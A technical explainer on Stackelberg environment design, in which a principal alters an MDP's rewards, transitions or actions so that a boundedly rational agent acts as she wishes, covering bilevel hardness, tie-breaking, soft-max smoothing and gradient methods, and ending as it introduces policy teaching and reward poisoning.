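# Stackelberg environment design: reshaping a decision process before a boundedly rational agent acts in it

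## What does it mean to design an environment for another decision maker?

Environment design is the problem of influencing another party's decisions by changing the conditions under which he makes them. It arises when one party cares about what another does but can neither act for him nor give him orders. For example, parents who want their child to come straight home from school can promise him more television time, or money for a snack on the way, but he still chooses his own route. Zhang and Parkes (2008) built a small simulation of this case in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. The child starts at school, in one corner of a grid of sixteen squares, and home is in the opposite corner. At each step he can move in any compass direction or stay put. He dislikes the road, enjoys the park and gets something out of reaching home; in their illustration he walks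 to the park and stays there. The parents want him home, preferably without a stop at the park, and have a limited budget for incentives. Zhang and Parkes set the budget so that it was enough for the second-best outcome (park first, then home) but seldom enough for the best one.

The operator of a website that depends on user contributions has much the same problem. *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) mentions badges and virtual points, which a site can award to encourage people to read and rate its content. The operator decides which badges to offer and how users earn them, and users decide whether to make the effort.

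In both cases, the principal (she) changes the environment and benefits from the result, and the agent (he) acts in it. Papers in this field also call the principal the interested party, leader, designer or teacher, and the agent the follower or learner.

### The agent's problem

To predict what a change will do, the principal needs a description of how the agent decides. Most of the work discussed here uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and the rewards the agent collects. For the child, the states are squares and the actions are steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the child reached the current state.

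A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and to every time step as well where time matters. One can picture the child's policy as an arrow drawn on each square. The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if he follows it; *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, for a task that ends after step $H$, as the expected sum of rewards from the current step $h$ to step $H$. The Q-value is the same quantity with the first action held fixed: take action $a$ now, whatever the policy recommends, and follow the policy afterwards. For an agent who chooses the best action at every step, the two are linked by

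$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right], \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V_{H+1} = 0$, because nothing follows the last step. The first equation splits the worth of an action into what it pays at once and what the agent can expect from the place where it lands him.

These equations can be solved by backward induction. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, and that reward is the state's value. At the step before, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value, already computed, of the state it leads to. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as finding the optimal decision at each step by reasoning backward from the end.

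If a task has no fixed end, the sum of rewards could grow without bound, so rewards are usually weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Discounting matters a good deal in the child's case, where Zhang and Parkes set $\gamma$ at 0.7. The park is two steps from school and home is six, so when he sets out, a reward at the park counts for about half its full value and a reward at home for about an eighth.

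Yu and Ho's model represents the principal's interests as a second set of rewards. She and the agent face the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each action gives him one reward and her another. She takes no actions within the process and can only alter it beforehand or, in some versions, intervene while he is choosing.

### The parts of a design problem

The general framework comes from *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) and is not limited to MDPs. The paper illustrates the framework's parts with a website, and the child's walk home fits the same framework.

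| Part | Website | Walk home |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the site | the squares between school and home |
| Agent model: parameters | preferences over parts of the site; time available | how much he likes the park and home, and dislikes the road |
| Agent model: agent function | does whatever on the site maximises his utility | follows the policy with the highest discounted reward |
| Environment change | add, remove or move parts of the interface | promise rewards on particular squares |
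| Admissible changes | stay within the template, keep the main components | no punishments; a cap on expected payments |
| Environment transition function | how the interface changes | adds the promised reward to the square's own |
| Goal function | time spent on the site, content contributed | child at home, preferably not by way of the park |

The agent has parameters $\theta$ and an agent function $f$, and in environment $e$ he makes some decision in the set $f(\theta, e)$. The principal picks an admissible change $\Delta$, and the environment transition function $F$ (distinct from the transition probabilities in an MDP) turns the old environment into $e' = F(e, \Delta)$. The agent then decides again in $e'$, and the goal function $G$ measures how much the outcome is worth to the principal.

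Whether a change is admissible may depend on what the agent ends up doing, since a promise of snack money costs the parents nothing on a day when the child goes elsewhere. The goal function may include the cost of the change. It may also include the agent's own parameters, which allows for an altruistic principal who wants him to do well by his own standards. Making no change is always admissible, so a principal who knows the agent fully need never end up worse off than if she had left things alone.

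The rest of the subject depends on the agent function $f$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the principal knows $f$ but generally does not know $\theta$, so she knows how the agent decides but has to find out what he wants. This assumption is odd for a human agent, because how people decide is almost as obscure as what they like. The definition does not require the agent to be clever, however. Zhang and colleagues state that $f$ includes any computational limits of the agent, so it could describe a child who looks only two squares ahead.

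They did not use that freedom. In their worked application, the agent solves a linear program exactly, minimising a linear cost subject to linear constraints. The two MDP papers of the year before likewise assume an agent who finds the optimal policy. In the second, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes call the planning assumption fundamental to their work and hard to satisfy, but add that it causes no major trouble if the agent can "almost plan". They offer no result to support this, and it is far from obvious, because a small planning error can lead the agent to take a quite different path, and the principal's payoff depends on the path. Yu and Ho later dropped the assumption and modelled agents who look only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the present.

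### Who moves first

The principal moves first and commits to a change in the environment, and the agent sees the change and responds to it. Games with this order of moves are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Yu and Ho describe their problem as a Stackelberg game. Zhang and colleagues interpret theirs as a game with the same order of moves, and observe that the principal's change and the agent's response form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each party's choice is the best available when it is made, given what will follow.

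Going first helps the principal because she can work out the agent's response in advance. For each promise the parents might make, they can predict which route the child would take, then choose the promise that leads to the route they like best. The principal's optimisation therefore contains the agent's as a constraint, which makes it a two-level problem that is generally hard to solve. If two routes are equally good for the child, the parents cannot tell which he will take, and Zhang and colleagues have the principal plan for the one that is worse for her.

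The agent takes the new environment as given and does not consider how his behaviour today will affect what the principal offers tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues call him myopic in this respect, although he may plan as far ahead as he likes within the environment. The assumption is harmless in a single encounter but restrictive over repeated ones, because a child who notices that each afternoon in the park brings a better offer has a reason to keep going there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and note that a forward-looking agent may try to steer the principal's choices.

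### Mechanism design and contract theory

Two older branches of economics deal with similar problems, and the differences help to mark out this one.

Mechanism design draws out private information so that a centre can make a good decision. In an auction, for example, bidders report what the goods are worth to them, and the rules use those reports to determine who gets what. In environment design the agent, not the centre, chooses the actions, and if the principal needs to know his preferences, she infers them from what he does. Zhang and Parkes rely on inference rather than questions because a principal who cannot impose actions on the agent is unlikely to get him to answer a long series of questions about his preferences.

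Contract theory is closer, and the words "principal" and "agent" come from there. One of its main concerns is moral hazard, which arises when an employer sees output but not effort and so has to pay for output, even though it depends partly on luck. Environment design mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that the principal observes the agent's actions. The parents know which way the child walked, and the site keeps a log of clicks. Contract theory also studies adverse selection, where the agent knows something about himself that the principal does not. Zhang and colleagues face that problem, but their principal interacts with the same agent repeatedly and gradually learns his preferences from his responses. They add that the principal can use means other than money to influence the agent.

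*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that reward design resembles the principal-agent problem but typically involves neither moral hazard nor adverse selection. The paper also cites work on incentive design in control theory, some of which gives the principal only partial information about the state that the agent influences. The distinction therefore depends on what the principal can observe, and parents who learn only whether the child was home by five face a contracting problem.

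Models also differ in who picks the policy. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) contrasts its setting with models in which the principal chooses the policy for both parties and the agent can only stop, so she needs a plan he will tolerate. In environment design, the agent chooses, and the principal has a limited budget for making some choices more attractive to him. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003) studied games in which an outside party can promise unlimited rewards, and found that she does not always have to pay what she promised, even when the players do as she wants. A principal with a fixed budget, such as a parent with a set allowance for snacks, cannot count on having such promises believed.

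### What the principal can change

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the environment as everything outside the agent, which gives the principal many things to change. In their second 2008 paper, Zhang and Parkes describe the general change as replacing one MDP with another that has new states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and even a new discount factor. Most papers change only one of these.

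The principal most often changes the agent's rewards. In Yu and Ho's version, she adds a positive or negative amount $c(s,a)$ to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ before the agent starts to act. The absolute values of these changes can add up to at most her budget $B$. Zhang and Parkes rule out negative amounts and cap the principal's expected payments under the policy she induces. Yu and Ho's budget suits a redesign of badges, where the effort goes into making the change, while Zhang and Parkes's suits snack money, which the principal pays only when the agent earns it.

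What the rewards attach to also matters. Zhang and Parkes give a two-state example in which the agent can stay or move, and the principal wants him to stay in either state. If she can reward only states, she cannot make him strictly prefer this, because each state would have to be better for him than the other. If she can reward a particular action in a particular state, then for any policy there are rewards that make him strictly prefer it, though they may exceed her budget.

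A designer can also change the transition probabilities, which determine how the world responds to the agent's actions. Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) do this in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* and leave the agent's rewards alone. They give the example of a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Demonstrations don't help much, and promising candy makes the child try harder without making him any better at riding. Safety wheels help, and the parent can raise them gradually until the child is riding an ordinary bicycle. The example suggests a general reason to change the transitions, which is that incentives affect what the agent wants without changing what he is able to do. Rabinovich and colleagues also report that one of their test environments contains behaviour that the incentive methods of Zhang and his co-authors cannot enforce.

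The principal can also remove actions. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) describes a robot that starts at the middle of the bottom edge of a grid and heads for one of the two top corners. An observer wants to know which corner as early as possible. In the original grid, the robot can go straight up for four steps without revealing its destination. If the observer removes only the first step upward, the robot has to start by going left or right, which reveals where it is heading. The shortest route to either corner is still six steps long, so the robot loses nothing. The principal gains information without any payment.

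All these changes are in place before the agent starts. Yu and Ho consider an alternative, the action nudge, in which the principal offers an extra reward for a certain action at the moment the agent is choosing. For example, a shop might show a coupon when a customer opens a particular page. The customer did not expect the coupon when planning how to reach that page, so it affects the current choice but not the customer's view of later rewards. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) studies a sequence of such offers, with a payment at each stage that depends on the agent's action.

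### Three rooms

A very small MDP can illustrate these ideas. Three rooms lie in a row, and the agent starts in the first. In room 1 he can leave and collect 2, or move on to room 2. In room 2 he can leave and collect 3, or move on to room 3, where he collects $R_{end}$ and the task ends. Moving on gives no reward itself. From room 1, the reward of 3 is one step ahead and $R_{end}$ is two steps ahead. The principal receives 10 if the agent reaches room 3 and nothing otherwise.

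In the aligned version $R_{end}$ is 5, so that both parties do best if he goes all the way. In the opposed version $R_{end}$ is 1, and her 10 would cost him 2, the difference between the 3 he could have had and the 1 he gets. Backward induction for a rational agent who does not discount gives these Q-values:

| Room | Leave | Move on, aligned | Move on, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
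| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In the aligned version, moving on from room 2 is worth 5 to the agent and leaving is worth 3, so he would move on. Room 2 is therefore worth 5 to him, and in room 1 he compares that 5 with 2 and moves on there too. He reaches room 3, the principal gets her 10, and she has no reason to change anything. Discounting changes this result only when $\gamma$ drops below about 0.63, because $5\gamma^2$ is then less than 2 and he leaves from room 1 straight away.

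In the opposed version he would leave room 2, because 3 is more than 1. Room 2 is then worth 3 to him, which is still more than the 2 available in room 1. He therefore walks to room 2 and leaves from there, and the principal gets nothing.

Suppose she may now change the environment. If she raises $R_{end}$ from 1 to slightly more than 3, an increase of a little over 2, he moves on in both rooms. Locking only the exit in room 2 fails, because entering room 2 then leads to a payoff of 1, and a rational agent foresees this and leaves from room 1 with 2. She would have to lock the exit in room 1 as well. A nudge also works and requires her to add the same amount as raising $R_{end}$. He walks to room 2 for the 3 in any case, and if she then unexpectedly offers him slightly more than 2 to move on, he continues to room 3.

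## Why is the principal's choice a two-level problem, and what makes it hard?

As the locked exit in room 2 showed, the principal cannot judge a change without working out the agent's new plan. For a principal who adds bonuses to his rewards, *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* states the resulting two-level problem in essentially this form:

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C},\ \pi} V(\pi, r^P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r^A + c).$$

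$r^A$ is the agent's reward function and $r^P$ is the principal's. $V(\pi, r)$ is the expected total reward from the starting state under policy $\pi$ when the rewards are $r$. The function $c$ gives the principal's bonuses $c(s,a)$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of bonus functions she may use, here those with no negative entries and a sum of at most $B$. The constraint is the agent's own optimization problem. In it, $\pi'$ ranges over all the policies available to him, and the arg max is the set of policies with the highest expected total reward for him once the bonuses are in place.

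Each level is easy to solve by itself. If the principal could dictate $\pi$, she would drop the constraint and solve an ordinary MDP with her own rewards. If $c$ were fixed, backward induction would give the agent's response. But she has to solve both levels together, because the value of a bonus depends on the agent's response, and the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving.

### Jumps and ties

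In the opposed version of the three rooms, the agent collects 3 for leaving room 2 and only 1 for reaching room 3. If the principal adds a bonus $c$ in room 3, moving on from room 2 is worth $1 + c$ to him. He still leaves with his 3 if $c$ is below 2, and she gets nothing, but if $c$ is above 2 he goes on and she gets 10. Her payoff is therefore flat except for a jump at $c = 2$. A bonus of 1.9 gives her no more than a bonus of zero, so she cannot find the right amount by raising the bonus a little and checking whether her payoff improves. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* makes the general point that two bonus schemes can be arbitrarily close and still give the principal very different payoffs, which is why the usual techniques for two-level problems do not help.

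At exactly $c = 2$, the agent gets 3 either way, so his rewards don't determine what he does. The formula above maximizes over both $\pi$ and $c$, so it assumes he chooses whichever of his best responses the principal likes most, which gives her 10. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it comes "with loss of generality". In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, and a weak one if he breaks them against her.

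*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* makes the pessimistic assumption, as Zhang, Chen and Parkes did, that the agent breaks ties against the principal. Under this assumption, there may be no cheapest offer that brings the agent to the principal's target. In a two-state example, one action keeps the agent where he is and gives him a reward of 0, while the other takes him to the target and gives him a reward of −1. An offer of exactly 1 for the second action leaves him indifferent, so he stays. Any offer above 1 works, but a slightly smaller one would work too, so no offer is the cheapest. The paper therefore looks for offers whose cost is within an arbitrarily small margin of the lower limit.

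Ties can also raise the principal's expected cost without changing where the agent ends up. In a second example, the agent can choose between an action that always reaches the target and one that reaches it half the time and otherwise leaves him to try again. The principal pays him 2 each time he takes either action, so he is indifferent between them at each step. Her expected cost is 2 if he takes the sure action and 4 if he keeps taking the other. Under the pessimistic convention, she expects to pay 4.

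The choice of tie-breaking convention usually matters little if the principal has some budget to spare. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* proves, for MDPs without cycles, that if one of the tied policies is strictly best for the principal, an arbitrarily small addition to the bonuses is enough to make the agent follow it. The construction adds a tiny extra bonus to every action she wants, and makes the extra in each state larger than the total extras the agent could still collect later, so an agent who deviates can never make up the loss.

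The convention does matter when the budget is exact. With exactly 2 to spend in the three rooms, the principal gets 10 under one convention and nothing under the other. A principal who spends as little as possible always ends up at the edge of a jump, where a small error in her estimate of the agent's values can leave her with nothing. If she thinks leaving room 2 is worth 3 to the agent and it is worth 3.01, she gets nothing from her bonus of 2 under either convention.

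### Which behaviour to pay for

Jumps would matter little if the agent had only a few possible responses. The principal could list the policies he might adopt, find the smallest bonuses that induce each one, and choose the best policy within her budget. A linear program easily finds the bonuses for any given policy, but there can be too many policies to list. With five actions in each of 20 states, there are $5^{20}$ policies, or about 95 trillion.

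Zhang and Parkes proved that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every instance of it would also give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one, so a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which one is given $n$ items, where item $i$ has value $v_i$ and weight $w_i$, and must choose which to pack to maximize their total value without exceeding a total weight of $W$.

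They turn any knapsack problem into a design problem with $2n + 2$ states. The agent starts in the first state and faces the items one after another. He takes or leaves each one, with two states per item to record his choice, and moves to a final state after the last item. Taking item $i$ costs him $w_i$ and gives the principal $v_i$. (The proof multiplies both amounts by $\gamma^{-i}$ to cancel the discounting that has built up by the time he reaches the item.) Without a bonus, he takes nothing. A bonus equal to $w_i$ is just enough to make him take item $i$, and it adds $w_i$ to her expected payments. If those payments are capped at $W$, she does best by offering bonuses for exactly the items in the best knapsack. A fast algorithm for all design problems would therefore solve all knapsack problems quickly too.

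The principal's choice is hard because she cannot assess a bonus by itself. Its worth depends on what else the budget could pay for. Suppose a parent has 10 to spend, and her child would do three chores, worth 30, 24 and 23 to her, for payments of 6, 5 and 5. The first chore gives the best value for money, but paying for it leaves her with 4, which is too little for either of the others, so she gets only 30 in value. The other two chores use the whole budget and are worth 47 together.

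*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* has a similar proof, with a random transition in place of Zhang and Parkes's sequence. The process moves at random from the start state to one of $N$ states, and in each of them the agent can take an action that benefits the principal but leaves him worse off. She has to decide beforehand which of these states will carry a bonus. Every bonus she offers counts against her budget, including those in states he never visits.

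Both proofs depend heavily on the budget. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, the principal has no spending limit. She wants the agent to reach a target with the highest possible probability, and to pay as little as possible for it. Because the agent is myopic, she can make him take an action by paying the difference between its immediate reward and the best immediate reward available in that state, plus a small amount to break the tie. Every action in a state therefore has a fixed price, and the two-level problem reduces to a single level in which she plans as though she were choosing the actions in the MDP herself and paying their prices. If she knows his rewards, she can use linear programs to find a solution as close to the cheapest as she likes in polynomial time.

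The problem becomes hard again if she knows only that his rewards are on some finite list. Finding offers that work for every type of agent on the list at the lowest worst-case cost is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-hard. If her offers can't depend on what he did earlier, the problem is somewhat easier but still NP-complete. It becomes tractable again if one type demands at least as much as every other type for every action in every state, because she can then plan for that type alone.

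### An exact method for small problems

A proof of hardness concerns the worst case and does not prevent anyone from solving moderate instances exactly. Zhang and Parkes do it with a mixed integer program, an optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For each state and action they introduce a switch $X_{sa}$, which is 1 if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and exactly one switch per state must be on. Two constraints then make the switches agree with his best response:

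$$V(s) \ge Q(s,a), \qquad V(s) \le Q(s,a) + M(1 - X_{sa}) \qquad \text{for all } s, a,$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are his values with the bonuses included and $M$ is a large constant. When a switch is off, $M$ makes the second constraint so loose that it has no effect. When it is on, the two constraints force $V(s)$ to equal $Q(s,a)$ while no other action has a higher Q-value, so the chosen action must be optimal for him. In room 2, for example, switching on "move on" sets $V$ to $1 + c$, and the first constraint then demands that $1 + c$ be at least 3. This is the condition $c \ge 2$ from before.

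The same switches also tie two other sets of values to the policy, the principal's gain and her expected payout. The program caps the payments and maximises her gain from the starting state. It accepts $c = 2$, so it breaks ties in her favour. Zhang and Parkes also give a strict version, in which the chosen action must beat every alternative by at least a small margin $\sigma$. In room 2 this raises the requirement to $c \ge 2 + \sigma$. If the principal cares about her gain net of payments, the problem is still NP-hard and the same kind of program solves it. Zhang and Parkes left open how hard the net version is without a cap.

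They timed the program on the walk-home problem, using a Pentium IV computer and a commercial solver. Problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds, and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The four extra states multiplied the time by 12 to 21, which is close to doubling it for each added state. If that rate held, 30 states would take three to five days. Machines and solvers are much faster now than in 2008, but at that rate a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more states in the same time. The method is therefore most useful for small problems and for checking faster methods.

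### Trees and deterministic processes

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* identifies two classes of problem that are still NP-hard but in which much larger instances are manageable. For both, it gives a fast approximation method with a guarantee, but the method needs a slightly larger budget.

In the first class, the MDP is a tree: actions can have random outcomes, but each state can be reached from only one other. Working back from the ends of the branches to the root, as in backward induction, is difficult because bonuses affect one another. A bonus far down a branch makes that branch more attractive to the agent, which changes the bonus the principal must offer higher up to steer the agent into or away from it. An algorithm that tracked every combination of bonuses would be too slow to be practical.

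An observation about indifference removes the obstacle. Suppose that the principal induces some policy with the smallest bonuses that will do it. Then in every state the agent's value, bonuses included, is the same as it was before she intervened. In the three rooms, a bonus of exactly 2 for moving on from room 2 raises that action from 1 to 3, which is what he could have had by leaving. Room 2 was worth 3 to him before and is worth 3 to him now, so his choice in room 1 is unaffected. Had she offered 5, room 2 would have become worth 6, and she would have had to reconsider room 1. With minimal bonuses, the price of an action is simply

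$$\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a),$$

where the Q-values come from the agent's original problem, without any bonuses, and have to be computed only once. The observation has a less technical side too. By his own reckoning, an agent who faces the cheapest possible bonuses gains nothing from them, since they only make good what he gives up.

The principal must still divide the budget among the branches. The algorithm splits it into small equal units. Working back from the final states, it computes, for every state and every number of units, the most the principal can get if she spends that much from that state onwards. For a state with two branches, it tries every way of splitting the units between them and weights each branch by the probability that the agent enters it. The amounts required are seldom whole numbers of units, so rounding wastes a little of the budget. If she allows herself a budget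 of $B(1 + \alpha)$, for any small $\alpha$ she chooses, such as 0.05, the algorithm gives her at least as much as the best design with budget $B$. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states and $1/\alpha$.

The second class consists of deterministic processes with a finite horizon. Several routes may lead to the same state, so the tree method fails because it would assign that state a different budget for each route. But each policy produces a single path, and the principal can induce a path if and only if the agent's reward on it is at most $B$ below his reward on his favourite path. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's favourite path gives him 8 and the principal 2, a second path gives him 7 and her 3.5, and her favourite gives him 6 and her 5. She can get at most 3.5 with a budget of 1, and 5 with a budget of 2.

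There may be far too many paths to list. The algorithm works backwards from the end and keeps, in each state, only those pairs of payoffs that no other pair beats for both parties. If all rewards are multiples of some unit $u$, there cannot be many such pairs, and the algorithm finds the exact optimum. For other rewards it rounds. With a horizon of $H$ steps, a budget of $B + Hu$ then brings the principal within $Hu$ of the best that $B$ could have achieved. (The chain of items in Zhang and Parkes's proof has no chance in it either, so rounding is what makes the difference. The same is true of knapsack problems, which are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately.)

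The paper tests this second algorithm on 10,000 random problems, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state, which are small enough to compare the results with an exhaustive search. The principal's payoff always fell between the guaranteed level and the true optimum, and came closer to the optimum as the unit shrank. However, the rewards were drawn randomly and independently for the two parties, so the simulations do not cover cases where their interests conflict systematically, as they may in applications.

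### Smoothing the agent's response

All these methods keep the agent perfectly rational. Another group of papers changes the agent, so that his behaviour shifts gradually as the bonuses grow. A soft-max agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely he follows his interests. At $\beta = 0$ he chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large he almost always takes the best action. In room 2, he moves on with probability $1/(1 + \exp(\beta(2 - c)))$. The table compares him with the rational agent. Its last two columns give the slope of the principal's expected payoff with respect to the bonus, once he is in room 2.

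| Bonus $c$ | Rational agent moves on | Soft-max agent ($\beta = 3$) moves on with probability | Slope, $\beta = 3$ | Slope, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.005 |
| 2 | depends on the tie | 0.50 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 3 | yes | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.005 |

With $\beta = 3$ the jump has become a slope, and a principal who starts at $c = 1$ can see that a larger bonus would help. With $\beta = 10$ the agent is closer to a rational one, but the principal's payoff is again nearly flat everywhere except around $c = 2$. To deal with this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, start with a low $\beta$, which keeps the landscape smooth, and raise it during the search to get closer to the problem they set out to solve.

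The soft-max formula can be derived from reward maximisation. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) add to the agent's reward $\lambda$ times the entropy of his policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. An agent who maximises this sum has exactly one optimal policy, the soft-max policy with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, where the Q-values include the entropy rewards still to come. Because the best response is unique, the principal no longer needs a convention for ties. Soft-max serves here as a mathematical device, whether or not people really choose this way. Thoma and colleagues cite earlier results that the smoothed problem approaches the original one at both levels as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

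At any fixed $\lambda$, however, the two problems can have different optimal designs. Suppose that the bonus in room 3 costs the principal $c$ whether or not the agent collects it. For a rational agent, she should offer a little over 2 and keep almost 8. For the soft-max agent with $\beta = 3$, again counting from room 2, the best bonus is about 3.1 and leaves her with about 6.5. The additional 1.1 protects her against his mistakes but is wasted if he makes none.

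### Following the gradient

Once the agent's response is smooth, the principal can improve a design in small steps, each in the direction in which her payoff rises fastest. To find that direction she has to differentiate through his response. If $x$ stands for whatever she controls and $F$ for her payoff, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \sum_{s,a} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} \, \frac{d\pi(a \mid s)}{dx}, \qquad \frac{d\pi(a \mid s)}{dx} = \beta\, \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\partial A(s,a)}{\partial x}.$$

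The first term is the direct effect of the change, such as its cost. The sum is the indirect effect, through the agent's behavior. The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better it is than what he can expect on average in that state. An action becomes more likely if the change raises its value by more than it raises the value of being in the state. In room 2, one more unit of bonus raises the Q-value of moving on by 1 and the value of the room by $p$, the probability that he moves on, so $p$ rises at the rate $\beta p(1-p)$. At $c = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ this rate is 0.75, and multiplying it by her 10 gives the 7.5 in the table. The soft-max formula avoids inverting the large matrix of second derivatives that general methods for two-level problems require, a step Thoma and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and potentially unstable.

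Chen and colleagues use this gradient for a designer who can alter rewards, transition probabilities or both. In each round, an inner loop approximately solves the agent's problem by repeatedly updating his Q-values and their derivatives, and an outer step then adjusts the design. After $K$ inner updates, the error in the derivatives is at most of order $K\gamma^K$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going from 50 to 100 updates cuts $K\gamma^K$ from about 0.26 to 0.003. After $T$ outer steps, the designer's loss is guaranteed to exceed the lowest possible loss by no more than order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

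Thoma and colleagues point out that this guarantee requires the designer's loss to be convex in the quantities she controls, or bowl-shaped, so that any point where it stops falling is a lowest point. This strong assumption fails even in the three-room example, where the principal's payoff as a function of the bonus curves upwards below $c = 2$ and downwards above it.

Thoma and colleagues do not assume convexity, and they prove a weaker result. Their principal may face many agents with different preferences, or one agent whose circumstances vary, and she wants a design that does well on average. One of their examples is a tax authority that sets rates for different households. The principal estimates the gradient from samples of the agents' behaviour, so she does not need to know how they work out their policies. The theorem assumes that her loss and its derivatives change at a limited rate,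 that rewards are bounded, and that the design has a bounded effect on rewards and on the logarithms of the transition probabilities. The sampled behaviour must also come from policies close to the agents' exact soft-max responses. If the step size and the agents' errors are both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the expected squared gradient after $T$ steps is also of that order, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

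A gradient near zero shows only that the principal has reached a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, and the design there may still be poor. In the earlier example, the bonus costs her $c$ in any event. With $\beta = 3$, if she starts with a bonus below about 0.9, small increases cost more than they bring in, so the method lowers the bonus to zero and leaves her with almost nothing. If she starts above 0.9, the method moves the bonus to 3.1, which gives her a payoff of 6.5.

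Noise in the estimates can sometimes help the principal escape such traps. In one experiment, Thoma and colleagues placed penalties on the squares of a four-room grid to steer an agent through a certain square on the way to one of two goals. Their method succeeded for the goal that required a detour. An adapted version of Chen and colleagues' exact-gradient method succeeded only for the other goal, where the shortest path already went through that square.

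Wei and colleagues avoid differentiating the agent's response by replacing the condition "each policy is a best response" with a condition on values. Given the bonuses, the total that the agents get from their policies must be at least the maximum they could get. Since it can never exceed that maximum, the gap between the two must be zero. The method does not assume that the response is unique, and it allows for several agents, each with his own MDP, whose combined behaviour determines the principal's payoff. The algorithm treats the bonuses and the policies as variables that the principal chooses jointly, and at each step it adjusts both to raise her payoff and close the gap. The effect of a bonus on the gap is easy to compute, because it is the difference between how often the candidate policy collects the bonus and how often a true best response would. The solution is a strong Stackelberg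 equilibrium, in which ties are broken in the principal's favour. They leave the pessimistic version for future work.

Their theorem bounds a measure that combines the remaining gap with how far the principal is from a stationary point. With step size $\xi$, the smallest value of this measure over $K$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{\xi} + \sqrt{1/(\xi K)}$, so if the step size is fixed, more steps shrink only the second term. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and bonuses, a smooth and bounded cost function, and a gap that is differentiable at every step. The last assumption can fail in room 2, where the best the agent can get is the larger of 3 and $1 + c$, which has a kink at $c = 2$. The optimum for a principal who pays for her bonuses is exactly at that kink, and the theorem covers her only if no step lands on it.

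The guarantee is again only for stationary points, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that there can be many. In a small example with two agents, the first changes his behaviour for a bonus of 1 and the second for a bonus of 2. The principal gains 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do. All four possible designs are stationary points, but her net payoff is 0 if she pays neither agent, 4 if she pays only the first, 3 if she pays only the second and 3 if she pays both.

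The same thing happened in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where the principal wanted two robots on a grid to reach goals they liked less than their favourite. They ran the algorithm three times with the same initial bonuses but different initial policies. The principal's net payoff was 0.07 when the algorithm started from the robots' best responses to those bonuses, 8.94 when it started from the policies that were best for her, and 1.75 when it started from a mix. All three runs converged, so a principal who relies on such a method has to try many starting points. Even then, she cannot tell how far her best result falls short of the optimum unless the problem is small enough to solve exactly.

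## How are policy teaching and reward poisoning related to it?

The principal's problem is much easier if she has already decided which policy she wants the agent to follow. She only has to find the smallest change that makes the agent choose that policy, without comparing trillions of policies or trying many starting points. Papers on policy teaching study this problem for someone who offers incentives, such as a parent or a website, while papers on reward poisoning study it for an attacker who tampers with the rewards that a learning system receives. The mathematics is nearly the same, so many results about attackers also apply to principals.

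### Which rewards make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, with the aim of working out an agent's rewards from his behaviour. A principal can use the same description to find which rewards would produce the behaviour she wants.

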